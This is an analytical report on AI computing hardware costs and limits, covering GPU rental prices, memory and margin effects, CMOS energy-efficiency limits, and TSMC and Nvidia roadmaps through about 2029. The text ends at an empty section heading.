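| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
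| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

The price of one-year GPU rental contracts fell about 24% a year for two years, so computing per dollar of rent grew 32% a year on unchanged hardware. By March 2026, contract prices had regained more than half of that loss, so computing per dollar grew only 10% a year from late 2023 to that month. The composite index barely moved during the rebound. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices, so in a shortage their GPUs sell out before the price rises.

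Rents on newer chips rose much faster. The B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April on an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing, according to the investor Tunguz. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that by September 7 the B200 was at $6.75 and the H100 had reached $3.28, up 22% in a month. Completed H100 rentals were back at $2.74 in mid-October, though on a different index.

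It is unclear which way rental prices have moved since then. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on November 28. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. These reports may cover different parts of the market, and one week's movement in a thinly traded index isn't enough to establish a trend.

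The H100, a chip from 2022, became more expensive to rent even as better chips arrived. Renters care about the cost of getting work done, so they will pay for an H100 up to the rent of a newer chip divided by how much faster that chip is. The B200 is 2.28 times as fast as the H100 in FP16. With B200s at $6.75 an hour, an H100 is worth up to $2.96 an hour, not far below the $3.28 people were paying.

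If new chips were plentiful, their rents would fall toward the cost of owning them. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, costs $1.84 an hour. An H100 would then rent for only about $0.73 an hour, compared with $3 when newer chips are scarce.

The shortage also delayed the new chips that would have ended it. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, which led some cloud operators to slow or abandon new installations. AI labs renewed their H100 contracts, some at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

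Renters have gained little from better hardware. At the September rents, a dollar of B200 time bought only 11% more FP16 operations than a dollar of H100 time. Companies that already owned GPUs collected most of the gain. High rents also keep old chips in use longer, which lowers their hourly cost. Spreading an H100's $30,000 price over six years instead of four cuts that cost from $0.86 to $0.57.

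### Which changes to extrapolate

Production costs are the part of chip prices most likely to follow a long-run trend. The cost per transistor has recently fallen about 16% a year, which means about 19% more transistors per dollar each year, and forecasters can extend that rate for as long as new process nodes keep arriving. More complex memory and packaging also add lasting costs, as does the growing amount of memory each GPU needs.

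A forecast shouldn't extend the 122% rise in memory prices beyond 2027. Suppliers have already agreed on many 2027 contracts, so buyers will probably pay those prices. After that, 80% margins give memory makers a strong reason to expand. TrendForce expects the stacking capacity of Samsung and SK hynix to grow 42% by the end of 2027. It also expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise more slowly through 2027, by 5% to 10% in the first quarter and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). But TrendForce still expects prices to rise, and it was wrong about 2026 only a few months in advance, so any date for the end of the shortage is a guess.

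Nvidia's margin belongs in a separate scenario because lower margins can't keep reducing prices indefinitely. A threefold gain from lower margins, spread over ten years, would add about 12% a year to performance per dollar and then stop. Margins could also rise, and an increase from 84% to 90% would cut performance per dollar by more than a third.

Nvidia's margin affects the price of a GPU more than the memory shortage does. If HBM fell from $32 to $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, a $55,000 Rubin would cost about $6,100 less, and its performance per dollar would rise 12%. Cutting Nvidia's margin on a B200 from 84% to 70% would raise that chip's performance per dollar by nearly 90%.

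## Physical limits on further improvement

Lower margins and cheaper memory can improve performance per dollar only so far. Further gains require better chips, and physics limits how much chips can improve. Researchers have estimated the remaining room for improvement from the minimum energy a calculation can use and the size of the smallest possible transistor.

Energy efficiency here means operations per joule. This equals FLOP/s per watt, because a watt is one joule per second. The H100's efficiency is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in dense FP16.

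### The least energy a switch can use

Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. That lowers the entropy (disorder) of the memory, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy as heat. The minimum is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer:

E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, it equals 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One FP16 operation on an H100 uses about 250 million times as much.

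Most of that gap can't be closed with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient CMOS could become. They round the Landauer limit to 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is closer to k_B × T than to k_B × T × ln 2, but the difference is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

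A transistor operating at the Landauer limit would be useless, because random thermal motion would constantly flip its bits. If the energy barrier protecting a bit is N times the limit, the chance of an error per switch is roughly 2⁻ᴺ, so a barrier of ten times the limit gives about one error in 1,000 switches. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch on each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, that is about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Limiting errors to one a year would require a barrier of about 89 times the Landauer limit, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

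Earlier studies put the minimum energy between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch. Ho and colleagues widen the range to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, allowing for a margin of one to two orders of magnitude. All of this energy counts as heat because CMOS circuits discharge their transistors abruptly and recover almost none of it.

### From one switch to one operation

A single operation needs many switches. Ho and colleagues start with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, which has 16 AND gates (6 transistors each), 8 full adders (28 each) and 4 half adders (12 each). The total is 368 transistors, which they reduce to 300 because designers can usually simplify a complete circuit a little. Only about 10% of a chip's transistors typically switch on each clock tick, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation.

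Real chips also need control logic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock tick, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16, that is about ten times as many transistors as the multiplier alone needs. Ho and colleagues therefore set the upper end at 3,000 switches by multiplying 300 transistors by ten and assuming that nearly all of them switch.

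Multiplying the two ranges gives a limit for transistors alone of between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations per joule.

### Wires and leakage

Each switch also has to charge a wire, which takes energy

E = C × L × V²,

where C is the wire's capacitance per meter, L its length and V the supply voltage. Wires already accounted for about half of the energy that switching used in 2004, and their share has probably grown since.

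| Input | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wire capacitance, farads per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per switch, nanometers | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | not estimated | 30 to 3,000 |

Capacitance has barely changed since 2007. Better insulation around the wires could reduce it by at most a factor of four, and thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Ho and colleagues estimate wire lengths by assuming that wires stay about five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates, which is 48 nanometers on a "3-nanometer" process. The upper end of the range uses a spacing of 38 nanometers, the industry roadmap's figure for 2037, and the lower end uses 2.5 nanometers.

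The theoretical minimum voltage is 36 millivolts, but at that level a transistor's on current is only about four times its off current, too small a difference for complex logic to work reliably. Simulated circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Below that, each operation takes so long that leakage cancels the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

Multiplying these inputs gives a limit for wires alone of 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but its leakage calculation uses about 10¹⁹ for the upper end, so the printed range is probably a mistake. This shouldn't affect the final estimate, which comes from the inputs. The upper end isn't achievable because a 12.5-nanometer wire at 0.1 volts would hold only 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than the Landauer limit. In the combined model, the transistor's energy keeps efficiency below about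 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

Leakage matters little. At the leakage rates of older flat transistors, an 80-billion-transistor chip would waste 520 watts even when idle. Modern transistors have a raised fin that the gate surrounds on three sides, and at the leakage measured in one such design, the same chip would waste about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their final model but warn that this works only if voltages stay high enough.

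They then draw random values for every input, add the transistor and wire energies, and repeat. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation (0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five) either side of this gives a range of about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

### How far current chips are from the limit

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the 4-bit limit must be converted to 16 bits before the two can be compared. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. The 16-bit limit is therefore 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or about 200 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary of the paper, they give the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

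The table repeats the calculation for newer chips. Nvidia hasn't published Rubin's power per GPU, so the Rubin column is an estimate. Wccftech lists up to 1,200 watts for a Blackwell GPU, so the 72 in a GB200 rack use about two-thirds of its 130 kilowatts. The same share of a Rubin rack's 220 kilowatts is about 2,000 watts per GPU.

| Format | Limit, trillion operations per joule | H100 headroom | B200 headroom | Rubin headroom |
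|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 210 | 130 | 150 |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 420 | 260 | 140 |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | none | 520 | 270 |

Rubin could therefore become roughly 140 to 270 times as efficient. The 4-bit row is the most trustworthy because it needs no conversion.

A chip's estimated headroom differs between number formats because the assumed limit rises fourfold each time the number of bits halves, while the chip's speed usually only doubles. The estimate of about 200 times therefore depends considerably on the simplifying assumption that energy scales with the square of the number of bits. If energy scaled only in proportion to the number of bits, the H100's 16-bit headroom would be about 830 times instead of 210.

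A 200-fold gain would have to come from both fewer switches per operation and less energy per switch. If 10% of the H100's 148,000 transistors per operation switch, each switch uses about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. In the middle of the paper's range, a 16-bit operation takes 4,800 switches instead of 14,800, a reduction by a factor of about three. Energy per switch would then have to fall by a factor of almost 70. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would reduce it by a factor of 12, and wires would have to become more than five times shorter to provide the rest.

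Nothing the industry has planned comes close to this. The roadmap's 0.6 volts and 190-nanometer wires would cut the energy a wire uses today by only a factor of 1.7. Most of the headroom depends on lowering the voltage further, but voltage stopped falling two decades ago because of leakage.

Still, known methods can close part of the gap. Nvidia's experimental 5-nanometer chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, within a factor of 49 of the limit, though it ran slowly and lacked the memory and networking of a full GPU.

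### How long the headroom would last

Koomey's law is the observation that the energy efficiency of computers doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time was 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years after that, according to studies that Ho and colleagues cite. This slowdown is consistent with the end of Dennard scaling.

A 140-fold gain is 7.1 doublings and a 270-fold gain is 8.1. The table shows how long Rubin's successors would take to achieve these gains at different measured rates. The first rate comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the second from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and the fourth from the 2023 Epoch AI study. The last comes from the 17-fold speedup of ordinary circuits between the K20X and the H100, adjusted for power.

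| Measured rate of energy efficiency | Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Years to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Nvidia GPU each year, FP16, 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 | 11–13 |
| Leading AI chips, FP16 on tensor cores | 40% | 2.0 | 14–16 |
| Koomey's law since 2000 | 29% | 2.7 | 19–22 |
| Machine learning GPUs, FP32 | 26% | 3.0 | 21–24 |
| Ordinary FP32 circuits, K20X to H100 | 20% | 3.8 | 27–31 |

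Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 2026 overview, still puts improvement at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the limit shifts that date by less than five years either way, so the date depends more on the rate of improvement than on the exact limit.

The slower rates are probably better guides, because the two fastest include the switch to tensor cores, which can't happen again. Since then, 16-bit efficiency has risen only about 1.4-fold in four years, from the H100 to Rubin, or 9% a year. FP8 efficiency tripled over the same period, or 32% a year, mostly because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Efficiency would also probably level off gradually, well before the limit, as each saving gets harder to find.

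### A plateau from transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, uses transistor size to predict that GPU speed will stop rising between 2027 and 2035.

Its performance model relates a GPU's FP32 speed, without tensor cores, to its design. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered 21 features of 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that two were enough:

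log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometers).

This equation accounts for 95% of the variation. Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. The equation also works fairly well for Blackwell Ultra, a chip released later. Wccftech reports that Blackwell Ultra has 20,480 cores. For that many cores and a 4-nanometer process, the equation predicts 6.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the actual speed is 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

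Historically, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's feature model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. For the limit on process size, they use a range with a median of about 1.5 nanometers and a practical floor of 0.7 nanometers, the width of the fin in a 2020 laboratory transistor. For comparison, a silicon atom is about 0.4 nanometers across.

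After transistors stop shrinking, a chip of fixed size can gain cores only by using fewer transistors for each. The study assumes the number per core can fall to roughly 1.3 million, compared with 600,000 in the GPU with the fewest per core in its data and about 10 million in Blackwell Ultra. Each simulated path therefore slows once, in 2030 on the median path, and goes flat in 2033.

The predicted ceiling is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. Current chips have reached the bottom of that range. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB200 reaches 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU, and AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in October 2024. The top of the range is about six times the MI325X's performance, and closing that gap would take six years at the historical doubling time of 2.3 years.

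The ceiling is almost irrelevant to AI, though, because it leaves out tensor cores. With them, the H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, and Rubin performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FP4 operations per second.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also convert their ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which can't be right. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in three years, so that range is the chip's total output before dividing by its price. For a $10,000 chip, the result would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

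### Objections to the plateau

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model treats the name of a process as a physical size. On a "3-nanometer" process, neighboring gates are 48 nanometers apart, so a future "0.7-nanometer" process needn't have any part that small, and reaching that process wouldn't mean transistors had stopped shrinking. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu know the names are imprecise but use them because the names have tracked real dimensions closely. That relationship may not hold near the limit. Transistors per square millimeter would be a better measure.

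Shrinking transistors is also only one of several ways to make a chip faster. The model holds chip size constant, whereas Blackwell doubled the silicon in a GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reply that a bigger GPU also costs more, so it doesn't improve performance per dollar. This argument assumes that silicon is the main cost, but the B200's two compute dies account for only 14% of its production cost.

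The study also leaves out stacking. It cites an estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of logic without too much overhead for wiring and power. Flash memory makers already stack more than 100 layers of memory cells, but those cells are mostly idle, whereas logic switches constantly and gives off more heat. A B200 produces about 0.6 watts of heat per square millimeter, so ten such layers would have to shed about 6 watts through the same area. Coolant would probably have to flow through the stack.

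Wires are a problem for both limits. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires within arithmetic circuits and assume these are representative. Reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules by their figures, so loading one 4-bit number uses as much energy as about 340 FP4 operations on Rubin. At their CMOS limit, the same load would use as much energy as 94,000 operations. Unless memory improves just as much, a chip near the limit would have to reuse each number tens of thousands of times to benefit. Memory bandwidth per watt on the best Nvidia GPUs has grown 19% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, compared with 55% for FP16 speed.

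GPUs use about 40% of a data center's power, according to Epoch AI's energy overview. Even if they used no energy and everything else stayed the same, the data center would do only 1.7 times as much work per joule.

### Whether energy already limits GPUs

Hardware forecasters disagree about how soon physical limits will matter. Some argue that power and cooling already determine what a GPU can do. If so, increasing transistor density without reducing the energy per switch is worth little, because the extra transistors just add dark silicon (parts of the chip that must stay off at any given time to limit power and heat). These forecasters also point out that designers are already responding by splitting chips into specialized circuits.

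Others answer that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed. A designer with more transistors could run all of them at a lower voltage and clock speed and still get more total performance. On this view, higher density can keep raising performance for some time even if transistors don't get more efficient.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation is evidence that energy is not a hard limit on performance. The B100 has twice as much silicon as the H100 and is 77% faster at the same power. If energy had been a hard limit, the extra silicon would have added almost no speed.

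Rubin is better evidence for the first position. It has many more transistors than Blackwell, yet its FP16 speed per watt is slightly lower. Designers can therefore trade energy use against silicon, but each further energy saving takes more silicon as voltage approaches its minimum.

That trade also makes stacking more plausible. As with the first dual-core processors, two slower layers can do 1.6 times the work of one fast layer for about the same heat. Adding another $900 of compute dies to a B200 would raise its $6,400 production cost by 14%, so performance per production dollar would rise about 40% before counting the cost of stacking itself. That cost would reduce the gain, but it could be substantial without eliminating it.

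### Technologies outside the limits

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to digital chips that compute with electric charge, discard energy at each switch and keep memory separate from logic. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, looks beyond such chips. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. At the Landauer limit, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, more than a million times as many as today's chips perform.

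This is an extreme upper bound because it leaves no margin for errors. If each erasure released 89 times the minimum, as in the reliability calculation above, the bound would drop to about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is still nearly 300 times the CMOS limit for 8-bit operations.

Reversible computing could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, since a circuit that never erases information has no minimum heat to release. Its gates keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs, and its power supply moves charge in and out gradually so that most of the energy can be reused. Charging a wire of resistance R and capacitance C to a voltage V wastes only about CV² × RC ÷ t if the charging time t is much longer than the wire's delay, RC. Running half as fast therefore halves the energy lost per operation, but doing the same work in the same time then takes twice as many circuits.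 Engineers have built small demonstration circuits, but a full AI processor is a long way off.

Optical technology is the most mature of the alternatives, at least for moving data. Light loses little energy over distance, and data centers already use optical links between machines. Calculating with light is much less developed. Companies have built working optical processors for matrix multiplication, but storing data and performing the other steps of a neural network still require electronics, and each conversion between light and electricity uses energy.

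Analog chips can multiply a matrix inside the memory that holds it. Each weight is stored as an electrical conductance and each input arrives as a voltage, so the current through a cell is their product, and the currents on a shared wire add up. This avoids most data movement, but noise limits the precision, and the converters between analog and digital signals use much of the energy saved. Working chips exist, including some products for small devices, but they haven't displaced digital chips for large models.

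Superconducting circuits lose almost no energy to electrical resistance, but most need cooling to about 4 K, where an ideal refrigerator would use 74 joules to remove each joule of heat. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K, but the energy used by an ideal refrigerator would exactly cancel that advantage. Any net gain therefore has to come from avoiding resistance and operating closer to the limit. These circuits remain mostly in laboratories, partly because large memories for them are hard to build.

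Of the four, only optical links have a noticeable share of AI computing in 2026. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argue that even a better technology would need a lot of time and money to catch up with the decades of research behind conventional transistors. That argument gets weaker if conventional chips stop improving, because the performance a rival technology has to match would stop rising.

### Headroom per joule and headroom per dollar

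A 200-fold gain in operations per joule wouldn't make computing 200 times cheaper, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity.

The same calculation for a Rubin rack uses Bank of America's price of $6 million and the assumptions in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center: electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overhead. Over four years, or 35,040 hours, the electricity costs

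220 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 35,040 h × $0.0834 ≈ $520,000,

or 8% of the combined $6.52 million.

| Change to the rack, at the same speed | Hardware and electricity | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.52 million | 1.00 |
| Twice as many operations per joule | $6.26 million | 1.04 |
| 200 times as many operations per joule | $6.00 million | 1.09 |
| Half the hardware price | $3.52 million | 1.85 |

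Free electricity would raise performance per dollar only 1.08-fold, because electricity makes up about 7% of the full cost in Epoch AI's model, which is $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Efficiency is worth somewhat more than that, since a site that needs less power also needs less cooling equipment and a smaller grid connection. But servers make up 60% of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so performance per dollar would rise only 1.67-fold even if every other cost disappeared along with the power use. The gain from eliminating power use lies somewhere between these two figures, because networking and some other costs don't depend on power.

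Energy efficiency is worth more where power is scarce. A data center owner who can't get a bigger grid connection can do more work only with more efficient chips, and may pay extra for them, which gives the chip's seller some of the benefit.

Electricity would make up much more of the total cost if hardware became cheap. The rack now costs about 11.5 times as much as its electricity. If hardware performance per dollar kept improving at its long-run rate of 41% a year and energy efficiency didn't improve at all, electricity would cost as much as the hardware in about seven years. If efficiency improved 20% a year, that would take 15 years. At 40% a year, electricity's share of the total cost would stay almost the same until efficiency reached its limit.

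At the CMOS limit, a dollar of electricity would buy about 1.1 × 10²² FP16 operations at the same power price and overhead, or 4.5 × 10²¹ at 40% utilization. That is about 2,600 times as many as a dollar of an H100's purchase price buys. If operations per dollar of hardware grew 41% a year, they would take 23 years to reach that level. Long before then, hardware prices would have to keep falling without most of the one-time gains that lowered them in the past.

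## Industry roadmaps and the assumptions of AI forecasts

Chipmakers announce their roadmaps years in advance, so part of the next few years' progress is already known. Most AI forecasts leave out the roadmaps and assume that computing gets cheaper at a single rate. Comparing that rate with the roadmaps is one way to check whether it is plausible.

### TSMC's next nodes

According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), developing a new node, building the factories and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. Nodes that reach mass production before about 2031 must therefore already be in development. After N2, TSMC's node names switch from nanometers to ångströms (tenths of a nanometer), so A14 is nominally a 1.4-nanometer node.

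| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | +15% | about −30% | 1.15× | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× (logic only) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about 1.20× | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | not published | not published | about 1.06× | 2029 |
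| A12 | A16 | not published | not published | not published | 2029 |

The N2 row combines the 30% average power reduction per node from OC3D's *TSMC forecast major improvements in new technology roadmap* with the density from PC Gamer's *New details of TSMC's next gen N2 chip tech aren't totally stellar*. Most of the other figures are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Chip density assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. A designer can choose the gain in the speed column, the gain in the power column, or some of each.

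A16 and A12 are the nodes TSMC designed for AI chips. They deliver power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC hasn't published A12's gains, but Tom's Hardware expects them to resemble those of A14 over N2.

The N2 and A14 rows, compounded using the midpoint of each range, cover about five years, from late 2023, when N3E entered volume production, to late 2028.

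| N3E to A14 | Total gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 1.15 × 1.20 = 1.38 | 7% |
| Speed of each circuit at the same power | 1.15 × 1.125 = 1.29 | 5% |
| Operations per joule at the same speed | 1.43 × 1.38 = 1.97 | 15% |
| Speed per unit area | 1.38 × 1.29 = 1.79 | 12% |

The last row applies if designers take all of the gain as speed, in which case a die of fixed size also uses 38% more power. TSMC's longer-run figures match the third row. OC3D reports a 4.2-fold cumulative gain in power efficiency by A14, equal to four successive 30% cuts in power (1 ÷ 0.7⁴). N7, four steps before A14, entered production in 2018, so the gain works out to 15% a year over ten years.

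If wafer prices stayed the same, the manufacturing improvements on TSMC's roadmap would increase speed per dollar of silicon by about 12% a year. AI chips' dense FP16 performance per dollar has grown by 41% a year, or about 24% without the one-time gain from FP16 hardware and tensor cores. On a logarithmic scale, 12% growth is about a third of 41% growth and half of 24% growth. Design, number formats and lower prices would have to provide the rest.

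Density is where the slowdown is clearest. The three steps from 12 to 3 nanometers each shrank a circuit between 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold, by the estimates in *Defying Moore*, while the next two steps are only 1.15-fold and 1.20-fold. (The comparison is a little unfair, because TSMC's newer figures include memory and analog circuits, which shrink less than logic. A14's gain for logic alone is 1.23-fold.)

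Wafers won't cost the same, either. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer costs $20,000, so with a 15% density gain, N2 transistors are cheaper only if an N2 wafer costs less than about $23,000. Press reports have put N2 wafers at around $30,000, which would make each transistor 30% more expensive. *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) cites consultants' data showing that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometer node in 2011. The estimates for the B200 and Rubin instead show a 29% fall, but the cost per transistor could well stop falling at N2.

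TSMC's margin could also shrink. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so customers paid about three times what their wafers cost to make. But TSMC has little reason to cut prices while demand exceeds what it can produce.

### Into the 2030s

The longest public roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research center that works with most of the large chipmakers. Its 2022 version projects a new node roughly every two years until A2 in 2036, with a switch to complementary field-effect transistors in the early 2030s. These stack the two kinds of transistor that CMOS logic needs instead of placing them side by side.

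The industry's other roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), projects a gate spacing for 2037 that would fit only 26% more gates along a line than a 3-nanometer process does, so most of the further growth in density has to come from stacking.

imec's dates have turned out to be early. It had A14 in 2026, two years before TSMC plans to produce it in volume, although a research center's date may mean only that the technology is ready. If the same delay applied to every later node, A2 would arrive around 2038.

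Predictions that transistors will soon stop shrinking have also been early. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the IRDS, expected lithography, the printing of circuits with light, to reach its limits around 2029, according to Constantin's essay. TSMC now plans two new nodes for that year using its current machines. Wei, its chief executive, said on the October 2026 earnings call that the company will adopt High-NA EUV machines, which print finer patterns, in 2030. According to a transcript of the call, larger masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, would follow in 2031.

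### Rubin Ultra, Feynman and bigger packages

Nvidia's public roadmap ends in 2028. In his March 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang promised a "brand new architecture" every year (NVIDIA, 2026). Rubin Ultra, with 144 GPUs in a new rack called Kyber, was due in 2027, and Feynman in 2028.

Feynman would be a bigger change than Rubin. Nvidia will stack its GPU dies on top of each other, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Ibarra and colleagues describe Rubin's internal design as a modest step from Blackwell's and Feynman as a completely new family, for which programmers will have to rewrite much of their low-level code. Feynman's early results may therefore understate what the chip can do, as the GB200's did. Feynman's circuits will be able to skip loading and storing zeros as well as multiplying by them.

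Memory should keep getting faster. Rubin uses HBM4, Rubin Ultra is to use HBM4E, and Feynman is to use custom HBM. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026) mentions an HBM4E stack from SK Hynix with 48 GB and 4 TB/s. Eight such stacks would supply 32 TB/s, 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth, with a third more capacity. Rubin shipped with less bandwidth than Nvidia had announced, so 32 TB/s is better treated as an upper estimate.

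Packages will grow much faster than transistors shrink. TSMC measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC (2026) announced in April that it is producing 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. Rubin has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. For 2029, TSMC plans to offer a 40-reticle system that takes up most of a wafer, as well as the stacking of A14 dies on other A14 dies. Feynman is due in 2028, so its stacked dies will presumably use an earlier node.

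The extra silicon and memory raise cost as well as speed, so any saving has to come from shorter connections. TSMC expects optical links inside the package to use half the energy of pluggable ones and have a tenth of the delay.

Huang claimed that a one-gigawatt data center would go from 2 million to 700 million tokens per second in two years. This 350-fold gain is per watt, not per dollar. It also relies on new software and on adding chips designed by Groq, each with only 500 megabytes of very fast memory. Huang suggested using these chips for about a quarter of a data center if much of its work needs high speed. Forecasters shouldn't treat the gain as a hardware trend.

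### How well earlier roadmaps held

| Plan | Outcome as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| TSMC: N2 in volume in the second half of 2025 | Started in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| TSMC: A16 in volume in the second half of 2026 | Moved to 2027 |
| Nvidia: Rubin in 2026 | Shipped, with 13% less memory bandwidth than announced |
| Nvidia: Rubin Ultra in 2027, with four compute dies | Reportedly reduced to two dies |
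| Nvidia: Kyber rack in 2027 | Reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| Nvidia: Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts | Off the roadmap, may return with Feynman |

The original dates are in TSMC's 2024 annual report. TSMC says A16 will still be ready in 2026 and that the later date reflects when customers want it. A14's test yields look good so far. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that nearly 90% of A14's memory test chips worked in July 2026, about two years before production, compared with just over 80% for N2 in April 2024. High yields on a repetitive test chip don't guarantee high yields on a processor, but they make a long delay less likely.

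Nvidia has met its planned dates for new GPU generations more reliably than its planned specifications. In June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov) reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra over manufacturing concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* puts the remaining version at roughly half the computing performance of the four-die design.

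A week later, SemiAnalysis reported the Kyber delay. The rack replaces more than 20,000 cables with a single 78-layer circuit board of almost a square meter, which suppliers have struggled to make without defects. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave up on a stopgap, two ordinary racks bolted back to back, after its largest customers objected. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say whether it meant the original or a revised one.

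Cutting Rubin Ultra from four compute dies to two would probably affect performance per dollar less than the headlines suggest. It would halve the speed of each GPU, but a GPU with half the dies should also cost less. Work that needs many closely connected GPUs would lose more, because no rack in 2027 would link more GPUs than Rubin's does now. A forecaster who tracks the speed of the best single GPU would see a year without progress, because a two-die Rubin Ultra has no more compute dies than Rubin.

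### What AI forecasts assume

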